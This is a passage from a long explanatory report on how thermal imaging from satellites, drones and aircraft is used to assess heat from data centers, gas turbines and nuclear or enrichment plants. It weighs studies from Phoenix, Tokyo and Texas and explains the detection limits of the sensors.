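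Marinoni's team also suggested that data centers might explain unusual regional warming of about 2 °C in the Bajío in Mexico and Aragon in Spain, and about 2.8 °C around Teresina in north-eastern Brazil. Aragon covers about 47,700 square kilometres, so warming all of it by 2 °C would take at least 550 gigawatts of heat, nearly 20 times Spain's average electricity use. The paper's source for Aragon is a study of heatwaves in the western Mediterranean, and weather on that scale is a far more likely cause of the warming there.

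### Could roofs and car parks explain it?

Judge thinks the concrete roofs and car parks of data centers are enough to account for the reported rise without any waste heat. According to Futurism's *Hot Commodity*, Andy Masley, a writer who often disputes claims about AI's environmental impact, also argues that sunlight on the buildings could produce the rise. Futurism notes that part of Masley's analysis relied on giving the paper to the AI model Claude, but his argument about sunlight does not depend on Claude.

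Replacing fields with roofs and roads can explain the warming at the centre of the pattern. A 500-metre cell covers 25 hectares. If roofs and roads are 5 °C warmer than the field they replaced, they must cover about 10 hectares to warm the cell by 2 °C. The example facility has 50 hectares of land for 100 megawatts. At the same density, a 20-megawatt site would have about 10 hectares, nearly all of which would have to be roofed or paved.

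New roofs and roads don't explain the warming farther out. For the land within 4.5 kilometres to average 1 °C warmer, they would have to cover a fifth of it, or nearly 13 square kilometres, which is more than 100 times the land the data center occupies. Some of the surrounding land probably was being built up in the same years, because companies tend to build data centers where new roads, power lines and industrial parks are going in. But that growth takes a decade, which is too slow to explain a reported temperature rise that took a month.

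Judge therefore overstates the case by saying that roofs and car parks are enough to explain the temperature rise. They could explain much of a rise at the site, but an error in the data or the comparison more likely explains the rise several kilometres away than either paving or heat from computers.

Judge's employer, the Uptime Institute, also certifies data centers, so it has an interest in the outcome. But Judge expects waste heat to matter more as sites grow and more of them burn gas for their own power.

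The dispute has reached local politics. Judge reports that during a heatwave in June 2026, residents of Slough, a large data-center hub west of London, complained that the buildings were creating hotspots above 36 °C. In the United States, the policy group Good Jobs First added heat islands to the harms it wants operators to address in agreements with local communities.

### Jing's study near Tokyo

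Jing's study, published in *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026, covers 12 data centers built between 2011 and 2025 in Inzai and Tama, two clusters near Tokyo named in Townhall's *Another False Claim About AI Data Centers Just Fell Apart* (2026). The team used 13 years of thermal imagery to compare the operating sites with control sites, and analysed day and night separately. This design addresses the main weaknesses of the earlier paper.

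By day, the ground at the data center became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler. Harper attributes this to modern roofs reflecting more sunlight than the cropland and open fields they replace. That is plausible for dry or harvested fields. It is less convincing for a growing crop, which reflects less sunlight than a white roof but cools itself by evaporating water. In the earlier mid-morning example, a white roof was 5 °C warmer than a crop.

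An incorrect emissivity could also account for some of the cooling. If the software still used 0.97, typical of cropland, for a roof with a true emissivity of 0.94, the roof would look about 2 °C too cold, an error as large as the whole reported effect.

Even if the roofs really are cooler, the cooling can't be used to measure the computers' effect, because a warehouse with the same roof would cool the ground by the same amount with nothing running inside. A 2 °C change from the roof could hide a real operating effect of, say, 0.3 °C in the daytime record.

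The night results are more informative. Harper reports negligible change directly over the facilities and less than 0.3 °C of warming across the cluster, which spans several kilometres. HeadTopics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate* puts the cluster's warming at about 0.20 °C, concentrated earlier in the night. Jing's team attributed the warming mainly to roads and buildings releasing heat they had absorbed during the day. The timing supports this explanation, since asphalt gradually cools overnight while data centers keep running.

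The strength of the night result depends on the instrument used, which neither Harper nor HeadTopics names. The daytime figures come from Landsat, which seldom records at night. A comparison of earlier and later hours could have come from ECOSTRESS or from MODIS, whose two satellites originally passed overhead at about 10:30 pm and 1:30 am.

If the sensor was MODIS, the mixed-pixel rule predicts negligible warming even for a data center with hot coolers, because a 100-megawatt site would add only 0.03 °C to a 1-kilometre pixel. The result would show that the heat doesn't spread widely, but the coolers could still have been hot. If the sensor was ECOSTRESS, a dry-cooled site of that size could warm one 70-metre pixel by up to 6 °C, so finding no warming would suggest that the sites were much smaller, lightly loaded or cooled by evaporation.

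Jing's team also looked at sites in dry and continental climates, where the ground became warmer at night during construction, before operators had installed any servers. The pattern matched that of ordinary commercial developments such as warehouses. A new data center can therefore produce night-time warming without any computing, so a night image alone cannot distinguish a finished shell from a working site.

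Twelve data centers in one humid metropolitan area cannot represent data centers worldwide. Thirteen years of images also cannot cover both the period before a 2011 building and the period after a 2025 one, so at least some sites must lack images from before or after. HeadTopics reports that the strongest analysis covers a single facility, chosen because its construction and operating periods were clearly separate, and that the daytime cooling of 1.8 to 2.2 °C comes from that site. The range reflects comparisons with several control areas, not differences among the 12 data centers.

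Jing works for the Makuhari Development Corporation. Makuhari is a business district in Chiba, the same prefecture as Inzai, and a local development company might have an interest in whether the public accepts data centers. This is a reason for other researchers to repeat the work, which they should be able to do because the team has released its satellite method as an open tool.

### Warmer air in Phoenix

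A data center can warm the air in a neighbourhood without noticeably warming the ground. According to ASU News, the Arizona State University measurements mentioned earlier are the first direct comparison of air temperatures upwind and downwind of data centers. David Sailor, Soroush Samareh Abolhassani and Eli Martin published them in the *Journal of Engineering for Sustainable Buildings and Cities*.

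Air downwind of the four Phoenix-area sites averaged 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than air upwind, and the largest difference was 2.2 °C, according to Question of Cities' *Data Center Waste Heat as an Emerging Urban Thermal Hazard*, a summary of the paper. Construction Dive reports that the warmer neighbourhoods were a third of a mile (about 540 metres) from the data centers.

The energy adds up here. Suppose a wind of 3 metres a second carries the exhaust away in a layer 500 metres wide and 100 metres deep. Warming that air by 0.8 °C takes:

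Q = 1.2 × 1,005 × (3 × 500 × 100) × 0.8 ≈ 145 MW

The largest of the four sites, at 169 megawatts, could supply that much heat, and a smaller site could warm a narrower or shallower plume by the same amount. Warming a thin layer of air takes far less heat than warming 314 square kilometres of ground, mainly because the wind carries the warmth away before it has to be maintained over a wide area.

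The plume would warm the ground beneath it only slightly. In a light wind, a surface exchanges 15 watts per square metre per degree, roughly 9 with the air and the rest as radiation. If the air stayed 0.8 °C warmer, the ground would therefore warm by about 9/15 of that, or 0.5 °C. But because the wind changes direction, a street that is downwind an eighth of the time would be only about 0.06 °C warmer on average, far too little to detect in even a year of Landsat images.

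Air and ground temperatures could move in opposite directions. A data center with a very reflective roof could have a cooler surface than the dry field it replaced, while its coolers warmed the air next door. Jing's results are consistent with this. Harper reports that in dry climates, air within a few hundred metres of concentrated cooling vents can be warmer by less than 1 °C. That is close to the Phoenix average, although the Phoenix peak was more than twice as high.

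Some of the difference in air temperature measured in Phoenix could come from trees, traffic and paving, which may differ between neighbourhoods on opposite sides of a data center. Driving the same streets again when the wind has reversed would be a good check, because heat from the data center should switch sides but heat from the paving should not. Sailor told ASU News that measurements in more kinds of weather would probably show larger effects, but this is still a prediction.

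Harper says that no major data-center market requires an assessment of temperature effects before construction, and suggests that planners and regulators could use Jing's satellite tool. The tool can show whether a development has warmed or cooled the land, but it cannot settle a complaint like the one in Slough, because residents feel the temperature of the air, which only thermometers in the street can measure.

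### What a change in the archive usually means

A 2 °C change, in either direction, at a data center in an old Landsat or MODIS record was most likely caused by construction rather than waste heat. The coolers of a working 100-megawatt site would add 0.12 °C to a 500-metre pixel, less than the 0.20 °C that Jing's team found across a whole cluster at night and attributed mostly to paving.

These archives are therefore more useful for dating construction than for dating the start of operations. An abrupt change in a field's temperature, by day or by night, is good evidence that someone has cleared or built on it. If the change came while visible-light images still showed cranes and bare earth, the computers could not have caused it. Even with clear images of the finished but idle building, the signal from starting the computers would be too small to detect at most of the sites in these studies.

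A dry-cooled gigawatt site would warm a 500-metre cell by about 1.2 °C if its whole fan deck lay inside that cell. This is six times the night-time warming of the Tokyo cluster, and unlike the cluster's warming, it should last until dawn.

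## What do high-resolution thermal images show?

SatVu's satellites measure temperature in patches 3.5 metres across. The example facility's fan deck would cover about 245 of these patches, but less than a third of a Landsat pixel. An analyst could therefore separate the coolers from the car park, and might notice if half the coolers were cold. Drone cameras show much finer detail, and most of the published thermal images of AI data centers come from drones.

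### What fits in a 3.5-metre pixel

Each pixel covers 12.25 square metres. Coolers fill the whole pixel in the middle of the fan deck, so it shows the full 10 °C of warming under the mixed-pixel rule. An isolated row of coolers is harder to measure. The 20-fan unit used in the earlier estimates is 2.5 metres wide, so it fills at most 71 percent of a pixel and warms it by about 7 °C. If the row straddles two pixels evenly, each warms by about 3.6 °C.

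The table gives the warming of a pixel centred on each target, assuming the target is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings.

| Target | 3.5 m pixel | 30 m pixel | 100 m pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fan deck, 55 by 55 m | 10 °C | 10 °C | 3 °C |
| Long single row of coolers, 2.5 m wide | 7 °C | 0.8 °C | 0.25 °C |
| One 20-fan cooler, 12.2 by 2.5 m | 7 °C | 0.3 °C | 0.03 °C |
| One fan, 0.96 m across | 0.6 °C | 0.01 °C | Under 0.001 °C |

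A large transformer, perhaps 10 metres by 5, would fill about four of the small pixels.

SatVu's camera has a sensitivity of about 2 °C, making it much noisier than Landsat's. The extra noise matters little because the small pixels separate the coolers from most of the surrounding roofs and roads. Reinicke and Haslehurst (2023) report in their conference slides, *Game Changing High Resolution Mid Wave Infrared Constellation from Satellite Vu*, that the camera can also film for up to 60 seconds at 25 frames a second. Averaging 25 frames would cut random noise to a fifth.

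The 3.5 metres is the spacing between measurements, and the optics may not resolve detail that fine. From about 500 kilometres up, a telescope working at 4.2 micrometres would have to be about 73 centimetres wide to separate objects 3.5 metres apart. ESA's *HotSat-1 Overview* describes a 100-kilogram platform for SatVu's first satellite, which probably carried a narrower telescope. Some of a cooler row's warmth would spill into neighbouring pixels, so the 7 °C in the table is optimistic. To do the same at Landsat's wavelength, the telescope would need to be 1.9 metres wide, which is the main reason a small satellite uses the mid-wave band.

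To identify the data-center equipment behind a warm pixel, the Federation of American Scientists advises using visible-light images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. One SatVu pixel covers the same area as 49 pixels of 50 centimetres. The analyst has to line up the two images by eye because the location error is up to 25 metres for nine images in ten, according to the 2023 slides.

### Sunlight and calibration

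A daytime mid-wave image mixes emitted heat with reflected sunlight. In the camera's band, 3.4 to 5.0 micrometres, roughly 8 watts per square metre of midday sunlight reaches the ground, while an ideal emitter at 27 °C gives off only about 5.7.

A metal panel at 27 °C with an emissivity of 0.7 emits 70 percent of the 5.7 watts, or about 4.0, so at night it appears to be at 17 °C. At midday it also reflects 30 percent of the sunlight, another 2.4 watts, and appears to be at 30 °C. The panel appears to warm by 13 degrees although its temperature has not changed. Concrete with an emissivity of 0.95 would appear to warm by only about 2 degrees.

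Sunlight interferes most at the short end of the band. At 3.5 micrometres, midday sunlight on the ground is about 15 times as strong as the ground's own emission, while at 4.8 micrometres it is weaker. Reinicke and Haslehurst list a "day filter", which presumably blocks the shorter wavelengths.

Even at night, a camera without absolute calibration gives only relative temperatures. It can show that one bank of coolers is brighter than the next, but not that either is at 35 °C. In May 2023, a month before HotSat-1's launch, Reinicke and Haslehurst still described calibration to absolute brightness as research and development. The company's catalogue entry now lists brightness temperature as a product, so the work has presumably advanced. However, its two announcements about data centers include no error figure.

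Relative temperatures are enough to compare identical coolers side by side under the same sky. Comparing uncalibrated images from two dates is harder because an analyst needs something in both scenes whose temperature is known, such as a lake.

### The Rockdale image

SatVu's image of Rockdale, Texas, shows a bitcoin mine, which uses specialised computers to earn cryptocurrency. SatVu says the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct thermal signatures that show which parts of the site are active. The company did not name the operator, but Rockdale is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which draws 700 megawatts, according to the news article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

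The image was at least about two years old when SatVu released it on 16 December 2025, although the company said it revealed "near-real-time activity". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1 took it before the camera failed, and the satellite worked only from June to December 2023.

The announcement gives no temperatures, electrical load, date or time for the image. Without the time of day, a reader can't judge how much of the brightness is reflected sunlight. It is still reasonable to infer that some sections were running and others were not if similar units next to each other looked very different. But a "dormant" section of a bitcoin mine might have been off for only a few hours, since miners in Texas often shut down briefly when electricity is expensive.

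The mine is also an imperfect stand-in for an AI data center. Many mining halls blow outside air past the computers and out through a wall or roof, with no separate cooling plant. An AI site with liquid-cooled chips sends its heat to coolers grouped in a few equipment yards or rooftop banks, which should make the heat easier to detect in thermal images.

The camera records only the outside of a building, although Thomas Cobti, a SatVu vice-president, told Payload that such images let you see "what is happening underneath the structure". By the earlier estimate, the computers in a well-insulated hall would warm its roof by about 0.2 °C, a tenth of the camera's stated sensitivity.

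### The satellites now in orbit

SatVu had no working satellite for more than two years. HotSat-2 reached orbit on 30 March 2026 (SatVu, 2026) and began commercial service on 29 June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). Its first released images show two refineries and a gas plant (SatVu, *First light, real insight*, 2026). HotSat-3 should launch by the end of 2026 (ISS Tracker, *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia*, 2026).

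Hydrosat, a company based in Washington and Luxembourg, advertises surface temperatures on 30-metre pixels with an error of less than 2 °C (Hydrosat, 2026). Pixels of that size can be resampled from coarser measurements, as Landsat's are. If Hydrosat's sensors really measure 30-metre patches, the example facility's whole fan deck would stand out, but a single row of coolers, with a signal of 0.8 °C, would fall within the error. Faleti (2026), in *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*, reports that the company is developing sharper thermal imaging, called Nyktòs, for governments' intelligence and surveillance missions. It would complement Osiris, a constellation Hydrosat also plans.

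### What SatVu promises investors

SatVu tells investors that its images can show a data center going live, often days or weeks before an announcement, and that its oversight works "24/7, regardless of weather". The weather claim is wrong because cloud blocks mid-wave infrared. The company's 2023 slides include cloud detection among its research tasks.

According to the slides, eight satellites would make 10 to 20 visits a day, so one satellite might make one or two. If clouds spoiled half of those, a customer who paid for every pass could get several clear images in a typical week, enough to date a data center's start-up to within days. Long cloudy spells would leave gaps.

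Thermal images could plausibly show when a dry-cooled data center starts operating, but SatVu has not demonstrated this with its data-center images. The company's two data-center announcements together contain one image of one site. A fair test would compare night images from before and after start-up with the operator's record of when the computers first drew power.

A campus that runs hotter than others could easily be more efficient, though the pitch treats it as less efficient. A site that cools its chips with 45 °C water has hotter coolers than one that relies on chillers, but it often uses less electricity for cooling.

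### Drones over AI data centers

A common type of thermal drone camera measures patches about 10 centimetres across from 100 metres away, which is fine enough to pick out a single fan. Most such cameras work in the long-wave band, where reflected sunlight interferes much less than at shorter infrared wavelengths, although the sun still warms the metal.

SynMax, an energy-data company, sells reports based on these flights. It has flown at least three times over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, that the developer DataOne is building for the AI cloud company Nebius. The plan is for six 50-megawatt units.

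An industry database listed the first unit as operating from October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reported that the unit's rooftop coolers were "uniformly cold" on 9 March and concluded that it was not running. SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June and attributed the warmer patches to sunshine on the roof and bare metal. On 25 June, some sections of the cooling banks were warm and others cool. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (2026) interprets this as a hall running at partial load.

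The change from cold to warm is the best published example of thermal images showing an AI data center starting up. The conclusion that the site was running at partial load is less certain, because an operator with spare coolers could idle some of them while the computers ran at full power.

Some equipment may have been drawing power for months while the coolers looked cold. *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*, by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, cites maintenance logs suggesting that the site's first gas generators started in October 2025. A couple living nearby had complained of noise since November.

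Both could be true if the load was small. Suppose the coolers would warm the air by 10 °C when shedding the unit's full 50 megawatts. If the computers drew 2 megawatts during testing and the operator ran every fan at full speed, the air would warm by only 0.4 °C. The cold images are good evidence that the hall was far below full power in March, but a few racks of servers could still have been running. The generators might also have been powering construction.

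Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks data centers through visible-light images and public records, put the site's computing capacity at 50 megawatts in July. This is the capacity of the installed equipment, so it is consistent with the site running at partial load. Epoch AI also noticed several new chillers on the ground that did not appear to be connected yet. Someone looking only at a thermal image could have mistaken them for idle ones.

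Flights over other sites give a mixed picture of the method:

- **Abilene, Texas.** SynMax found warmth across all the cooling equipment of the first two buildings at Stargate, a campus built for OpenAI. The operator, Crusoe, reported that the site opened on 30 September 2025, so the images agree with what it had already announced.
- **Red Oak, Texas.** In January 2026, SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* (2026) judged a 52-megawatt hall to be operating when the industry database still listed it as under construction, with a start-up date more than five weeks away. This would be a real success for go-live detection if the operator confirmed it.
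- **Ashburn, Virginia.** SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update* (2025) found two Microsoft units still under construction on 16 December 2025, although their listed start-up date had passed. Visible construction work settled the matter without any need for thermal data.
- **Afton, Texas.** SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 Operational* (2026) reports warm to hot rows of heat exchangers on 31 July, with the hall roof warm behind them. The heat exchangers are good evidence. The roof is not, since the Texas sun would warm it far more than the computers could.

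SynMax sells these conclusions to energy traders and other clients, so it has a reason to sound certain. However, it publishes visible and thermal images side by side, which lets readers check part of the reasoning.

### Counting xAI's gas turbines

The thermal images with the greatest public effect show power equipment. xAI brought gas turbines to its Colossus site in Memphis without air permits. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, photographed the site from an aircraft and counted 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, then said xAI had told him only 15 were operating.

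The group flew again days later with a thermal camera, on 24 April according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The organisation's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025) reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat.

Gas Outlook's *xAI data centre emits plumes of pollution, new video shows* describes similar evidence from a second kind of camera. Oil Field Witness, an environmental group, filmed the footage on 13 May with an optical gas imaging camera. These cameras filter for a narrow band in which methane and similar gases absorb and emit infrared, so they can show plumes that are nearly invisible to an ordinary thermal camera. Earlier that month, the local chamber of commerce had said the turbines were "being demobilized". Hot water vapour can also show up in such a camera,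 so the video is stronger evidence that turbines were running than of how much methane they released.

Ordinary satellite images can also show how many turbines are on a site, but not how many are running. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) cites a satellite image from 1 July showing at least 24 turbines still on site.

xAI later parked 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second Memphis-area data center. Evan Simon, a Floodlight reporter, flew a thermal drone there in late January 2026 from the garden of a neighbour whose view of the site was blocked by fences and trees. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the turbines were running without permits. Mississippi's regulator maintained that they were mobile units and needed none.

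Three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, reviewed the footage before Floodlight published the count, according to *Inside the reporting*, Gillies's interview with Simon. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 of the 27 turbines since at least November, which fits well with 15 running on one day. A clear sky and a cold background of snow from a recent storm also helped the imaging.

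At Vineland, SynMax counted hot exhaust stacks on about 25 of 62 gas generators in June, and Floodlight counted at least 45 in August. The state imposed a penalty in September over the 62 unpermitted units (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*). Simon (2026, *The investigation into the NJ data center emitting staggering amounts of pollution*) credits a thermal drone with uncovering the generators, but Floodlight reported in August that state inspectors noticed them on 29 July.

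### Why exhaust stacks are easier to see than server heat

A gas turbine's exhaust carries nearly twice as much energy as the turbine delivers as electricity, and that heat leaves at several hundred degrees through an opening of a few square metres. By contrast, a dry cooler spreads 1 megawatt of heat over about 30 square metres at only 10 °C above its surroundings.

Hot metal stands out from the ground far more than a warm deck does, especially in the mid-wave band. In the long-wave band, metal at 300 °C is nearly ten times as bright as ground at 22 °C, while a deck at 32 °C is only about 16 percent brighter. At 4.2 micrometres, in SatVu's mid-wave band, the metal is about 280 times as bright as the ground and the deck is 46 percent brighter. One square metre of that metal would make a whole 3.5-metre pixel appear to be at about 130 °C.

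No sunlit roof or car park comes close to that temperature, so the errors that affect images of cooler objects matter little. Even a stack with an emissivity of 0.3 would appear about three times as bright as the ground to a drone camera. Counting hot stacks is therefore one of the most reliable uses of thermal imaging at a data center. The main risk is counting a turbine that stopped an hour or two earlier and is still warm, but this could hardly explain the gap between 15 and 33 at Colossus.

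Many turbines reduce their airflow at lower power, which keeps the exhaust almost as hot, so a hot stack does not show how hard the turbine is working. In PBS's *We Saw What AI Data Centers Don't Want You to See*, a film that follows Simon to Abilene, the team infers from a bright stack that the turbine is running "full tilt", which the image can't establish.

Cold stacks are even weaker evidence of what the computers are doing. On the day PBS filmed at Abilene in 2026, it found only one of the site's ten gas turbines running. Crusoe had already started up two 120-megawatt buildings there, which were presumably drawing most of their power from the grid.

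## What has thermal imaging revealed about power plants and nuclear sites?

Thermal images can show whether a very large power plant or nuclear site is running, but a single estimate of how much heat it releases can easily be wrong by 20 percent or more. These sites are a better test of the method than data centers because they release hundreds or thousands of megawatts of heat, and their operators' records often show what the plant was doing at the time.

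A reactor that generates 1 gigawatt of electricity gives off about 2 gigawatts of heat, 20 times as much as the example data center. In the mid-1960s, Britain's electricity board began recording the warm water from its power stations in thermal infrared, according to Rodgers in *Remote Sensing of Power Station Thermal Discharges*. It wanted to predict how warm water from a new coastal station would spread.

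Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, examined whether satellites could confirm that countries had stopped making material for nuclear weapons, as the United States, Russia, Britain and France had announced. They studied plutonium-production reactors and gaseous-diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. The compressors in a diffusion plant turn more than 90 percent of its electricity into heat.

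### Warm water from reactors

Many of these reactors took in water from a river or lake and returned it hot. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, two reactors, each of more than 2.5 gigawatts, discharged hot water into swamps beside the river. A thermal image from an aircraft shows streams about 4 kilometres long and at least 5 °C warmer than the river.

Landsat 5 images of Ozersk, a Russian weapons complex, show why warm water doesn't reveal what a reactor is making. In August 1987, the water discharged into Lake Kyzyltash was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. By May 1993 all five plutonium reactors had reportedly closed, yet the warm area was larger and up to 15 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. Zhang and von Hippel attribute the heat to reactors that made tritium, another weapons material. The lake was probably colder in May than in August, which would also have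 increased the temperature difference.

A large enough river can dilute even a reactor's heat until thermal sensors cannot detect it. One gigawatt of heat, fully mixed into a flow of 1,200 cubic metres per second, warms the water by only 0.2 °C, the smallest difference ASTER could detect.

A cooling pond keeps the heat in one place, so an analyst can try to calculate the power from the pond's temperature:

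Q = K · A · (T_s − T_e)

The heat a plant releases through its cooling pond can be estimated by multiplying the pond's area by how much warmer its surface is, on average, than it would be with the plant off, and by the heat each square metre loses per degree of warming, typically 20 to 40 watts depending on the weather. Zhang and von Hippel illustrate the method with Chernobyl, whose pond Landsat 5 recorded on 22 April 1986, four days before the accident, and again on 8 May, after the plant had shut down. With their assumed temperatures, the plant would warm the surface by about 9 °C on average. A pond of 20 square kilometres would then be shedding between 3.6 and 7.2 gigawatts, which could mean two reactors at full power or nearly four. An analyst would need good wind and humidity data to narrow that range.

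If the discharge is easy to see, the water's temperature and flow rate give the plant's power more directly. *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project*, an online account of a US research satellite, states that thermal images of the discharge can be used to calculate a plant's energy output. But a thermal camera measures only temperature, so the flow rate has to come from another source. At Comanche Peak, a Texas nuclear plant that the satellite imaged in September 2000, the discharge pipe was also about 10 metres below the surface, so the water could mix with the surrounding water before the camera could detect its heat.

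### The Pilgrim plume

The Multispectral Thermal Imager had 20-metre thermal pixels, much sharper than Landsat's. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes how Savannah River National Laboratory tested it at five US nuclear plants with the operators' permission. One plant was on the ocean, two had cooling lakes, one had cooling canals and one had cooling towers. Over about two years the satellite collected 10 to 33 clear images of each plant, while researchers on the ground measured water temperatures or, at the plant with cooling towers, the air temperature and humidity inside a tower.

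The ocean site was the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. In one image, the current carried the warm water straight out to sea. In another, it carried the water along the shore, past the plant's cooling-water intake. Currents can therefore change the shape of a plume without any change in the plant's power, so the area of warm water alone is a poor measure of load. Garrett's team used a computer simulation of the currents to interpret the images and estimate what happened between them.

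*Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Thermal Discharge Retrievals with Ground Truth* compared sixteen Pilgrim images, taken between August 2000 and July 2001, with measurements from six buoys. The water temperature changed so sharply over short distances that the researchers had to align every image precisely. A small error in position would have matched a buoy in warm water with a pixel of cold water. The same problem arises when imaging a row of coolers 2.5 metres wide.

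An earlier paper by Garrett, *Cooling Lake Simulations Compared to Thermal Imagery and Dye Tracers* (1997), similarly found generally good agreement between simulated and measured temperatures at two Savannah River cooling lakes. Agreement was better at the smaller lake, which received more heat for its size. Changing winds may explain part of the difference.

### Hot roofs at Portsmouth

The gaseous-diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, resembled a data center more than any reactor did. Its three main buildings had roofs of 11 to 13 hectares each. The plant typically drew about 1,000 megawatts, or 2.6 kilowatts per square metre of building. The example data center would draw 2 kilowatts per square metre with the 50,000-square-metre roof assumed earlier.

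Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, searched ten years of Landsat 5 images of the Portsmouth enrichment plant. About 50 of the 200 archived images were usable, or about five a year. Bernstein analysed two, both taken at about 9:45 in the morning. The table gives each roof's temperature above the scene average.

| Building | 16 February 1991, windy | 12 March 1994, calm | Activity in 1994 |
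|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C | Little changed since 1991 |
| 330 | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C | Running |
| 326 | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C | 85 to 90 percent of the enrichment stages shut down |

All three buildings stood out clearly in both images. Building 326 was less than 1 °C cooler than building 333 in 1991 and 4 °C cooler in 1994, as one would expect after the operator shut down most of its machinery. Bernstein did not treat this as proof, because the image supplier's smoothing of the data could account for about 2 °C of the gap, and a 5 percent change in one roof's emissivity could account for another 2 or 3 °C.

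Even with nearly nine-tenths of its machinery off, Building 326 had a roof 17.7 °C warmer than the surroundings. Bernstein estimated that the morning sun could contribute 10 to 15 °C. Anyone who had only the 1994 image would probably have concluded that the building was busy.

To separate the plant's heat from the sun's, Bernstein calculated how warm the roof would be without sunlight. The heat that passes up through the roof must equal the heat that leaves its top:

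(k / d) · (T_in − T_roof) = C · (T_roof − T_air) + εσ · (T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

Here k is the roof's conductivity (0.5 watts per metre per degree), d is its thickness (0.1 metres) and C is the heat lost to still air (10 watts per square metre per degree). With air at 60 °C under the ceiling and 4 °C outside, the roof would be at 18 °C, 14 degrees warmer than the outside air. On a 35 °C summer day it would be only 6 degrees warmer.

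A data hall's roof would warm far less than Portsmouth's, although the power per square metre is similar. For each degree of temperature difference across the roof, Portsmouth's let through 25 times as much heat as the insulated data-center roof assumed earlier, and the air beneath it was much hotter.

Zhang and von Hippel suggest comparing thermal images from a calm day and a windy day to tell a warm roof from one that merely has a different emissivity. Wind cools a warm roof but does not change its emissivity. The comparison can't show whether machinery or sunshine warmed the roof, because wind cools the roof in either case.

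### Smaller plants and the detection limit

The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, China, is closer in size to the example data center. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that it drew about 86 megawatts at its final capacity, in a building 600 metres long and 60 metres wide. The building did not stand out in a Landsat 5 thermal image from February 1989. The image cannot show whether the plant was off or its heat was too faint for the sensor.

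A visible-light image from February 2000, with 1-metre resolution, was more useful. It showed no vapour above the enrichment plant's 16 cooling-tower cells, while a coal-fired plant nearby was producing plumes. Since the weather that morning allowed plumes to form, the enrichment plant was probably off.

Landsat 5 images also showed no convincing signal at two centrifuge plants, at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. Centrifuges need roughly a tenth as much electricity as gaseous diffusion for the same output. By Zhang and von Hippel's figures, the Almelo plant would have released only about 2 to 7 megawatts of heat from a building about the size of one pixel.

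They also gave a general rule for targets smaller than a pixel:

A · (T − T_b) ≥ A_p · ΔT_min

Here A is the area of the warm target, T is its temperature, T_b is the background temperature, A_p is the area of a pixel and ΔT_min is the smallest temperature difference the sensor can detect. This detection limit is a rearrangement of the mixed-pixel rule. The right-hand side is 7,000 to 14,000 square-metre-degrees for Landsat 5, about 2,000 to 4,000 for Landsat 7, and 1,600 for ASTER.

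A cooling tower at Seversk, a Russian plutonium site, had an opening of about 700 square metres and a plume 14.5 °C warmer than the air. Multiplying the two gives about 10,000 m²·°C, which is near the detection limit for Landsat 5 and well above the limits for the other two. The same product for the example data center's fan deck is 30,000 m²·°C, so in principle all three could have detected it.

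In practice, background variation makes this limit too optimistic. Zhang and von Hippel recognised that a roof would need to be warmer than the threshold to allow for sun and wind, and concluded that satellites could supplement inspections but not replace them.

### Estimating heat from a cooling tower

An analyst needs to know the temperature inside a cooling tower to calculate how much heat it sheds, but the tower's geometry and moist exhaust distort that temperature in a thermal image. *Remote Technology Sees Through Ice, Snow and Hot Air*, a news release from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes the problem as working out how a photon bounces around inside a tower before it comes out.

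Montanaro simulated a tower in three dimensions and calculated the camera's error for 32,400 combinations of conditions, including the emissivity of the fan blades, the sky temperature, the viewing angle and the plume length. Aleman and Garrett put the results into their program as a short formula.

The program's manual includes sample values for a camera about 107 metres above the ground on a 23 °C day. With those values, the formula gives a reading 1.8 °C too cold when the fan blades are in view and 0.8 °C too cold when the camera records only the cavity. If the blades' emissivity were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the error with the blades in view would be nearly 4 °C.

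Errors of this size matter because a tower's exhaust is often only a few degrees warmer than the air. If the exhaust that day were actually at 27 °C and saturated with vapour, an analyst who knew the airflow but used a temperature 1.8 °C too low would underestimate the heat by about a third.

After correcting the temperature, the program starts with an estimate of how hot the water is when it enters the tower, calculates how hot the exhaust would be, compares that with the image and adjusts the estimate until the two match. The calculation requires weather data, the size of the tower, the flow of water and, when the fans are on, the flow of air. If the image is taken at more than about 45 degrees from vertical, the ring around the fan usually hides the whole opening, and an estimate based only on the deck and the ring is much less certain.

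Aleman and Garrett tested the tower model against measurements at Savannah River. The table shows how much the water cooled in two of the towers.

| Tower | Fans | Measured cooling, average | Model's cooling, average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area | On | 3.18 °C | 3.17 °C | 0.60 °C (19%) |
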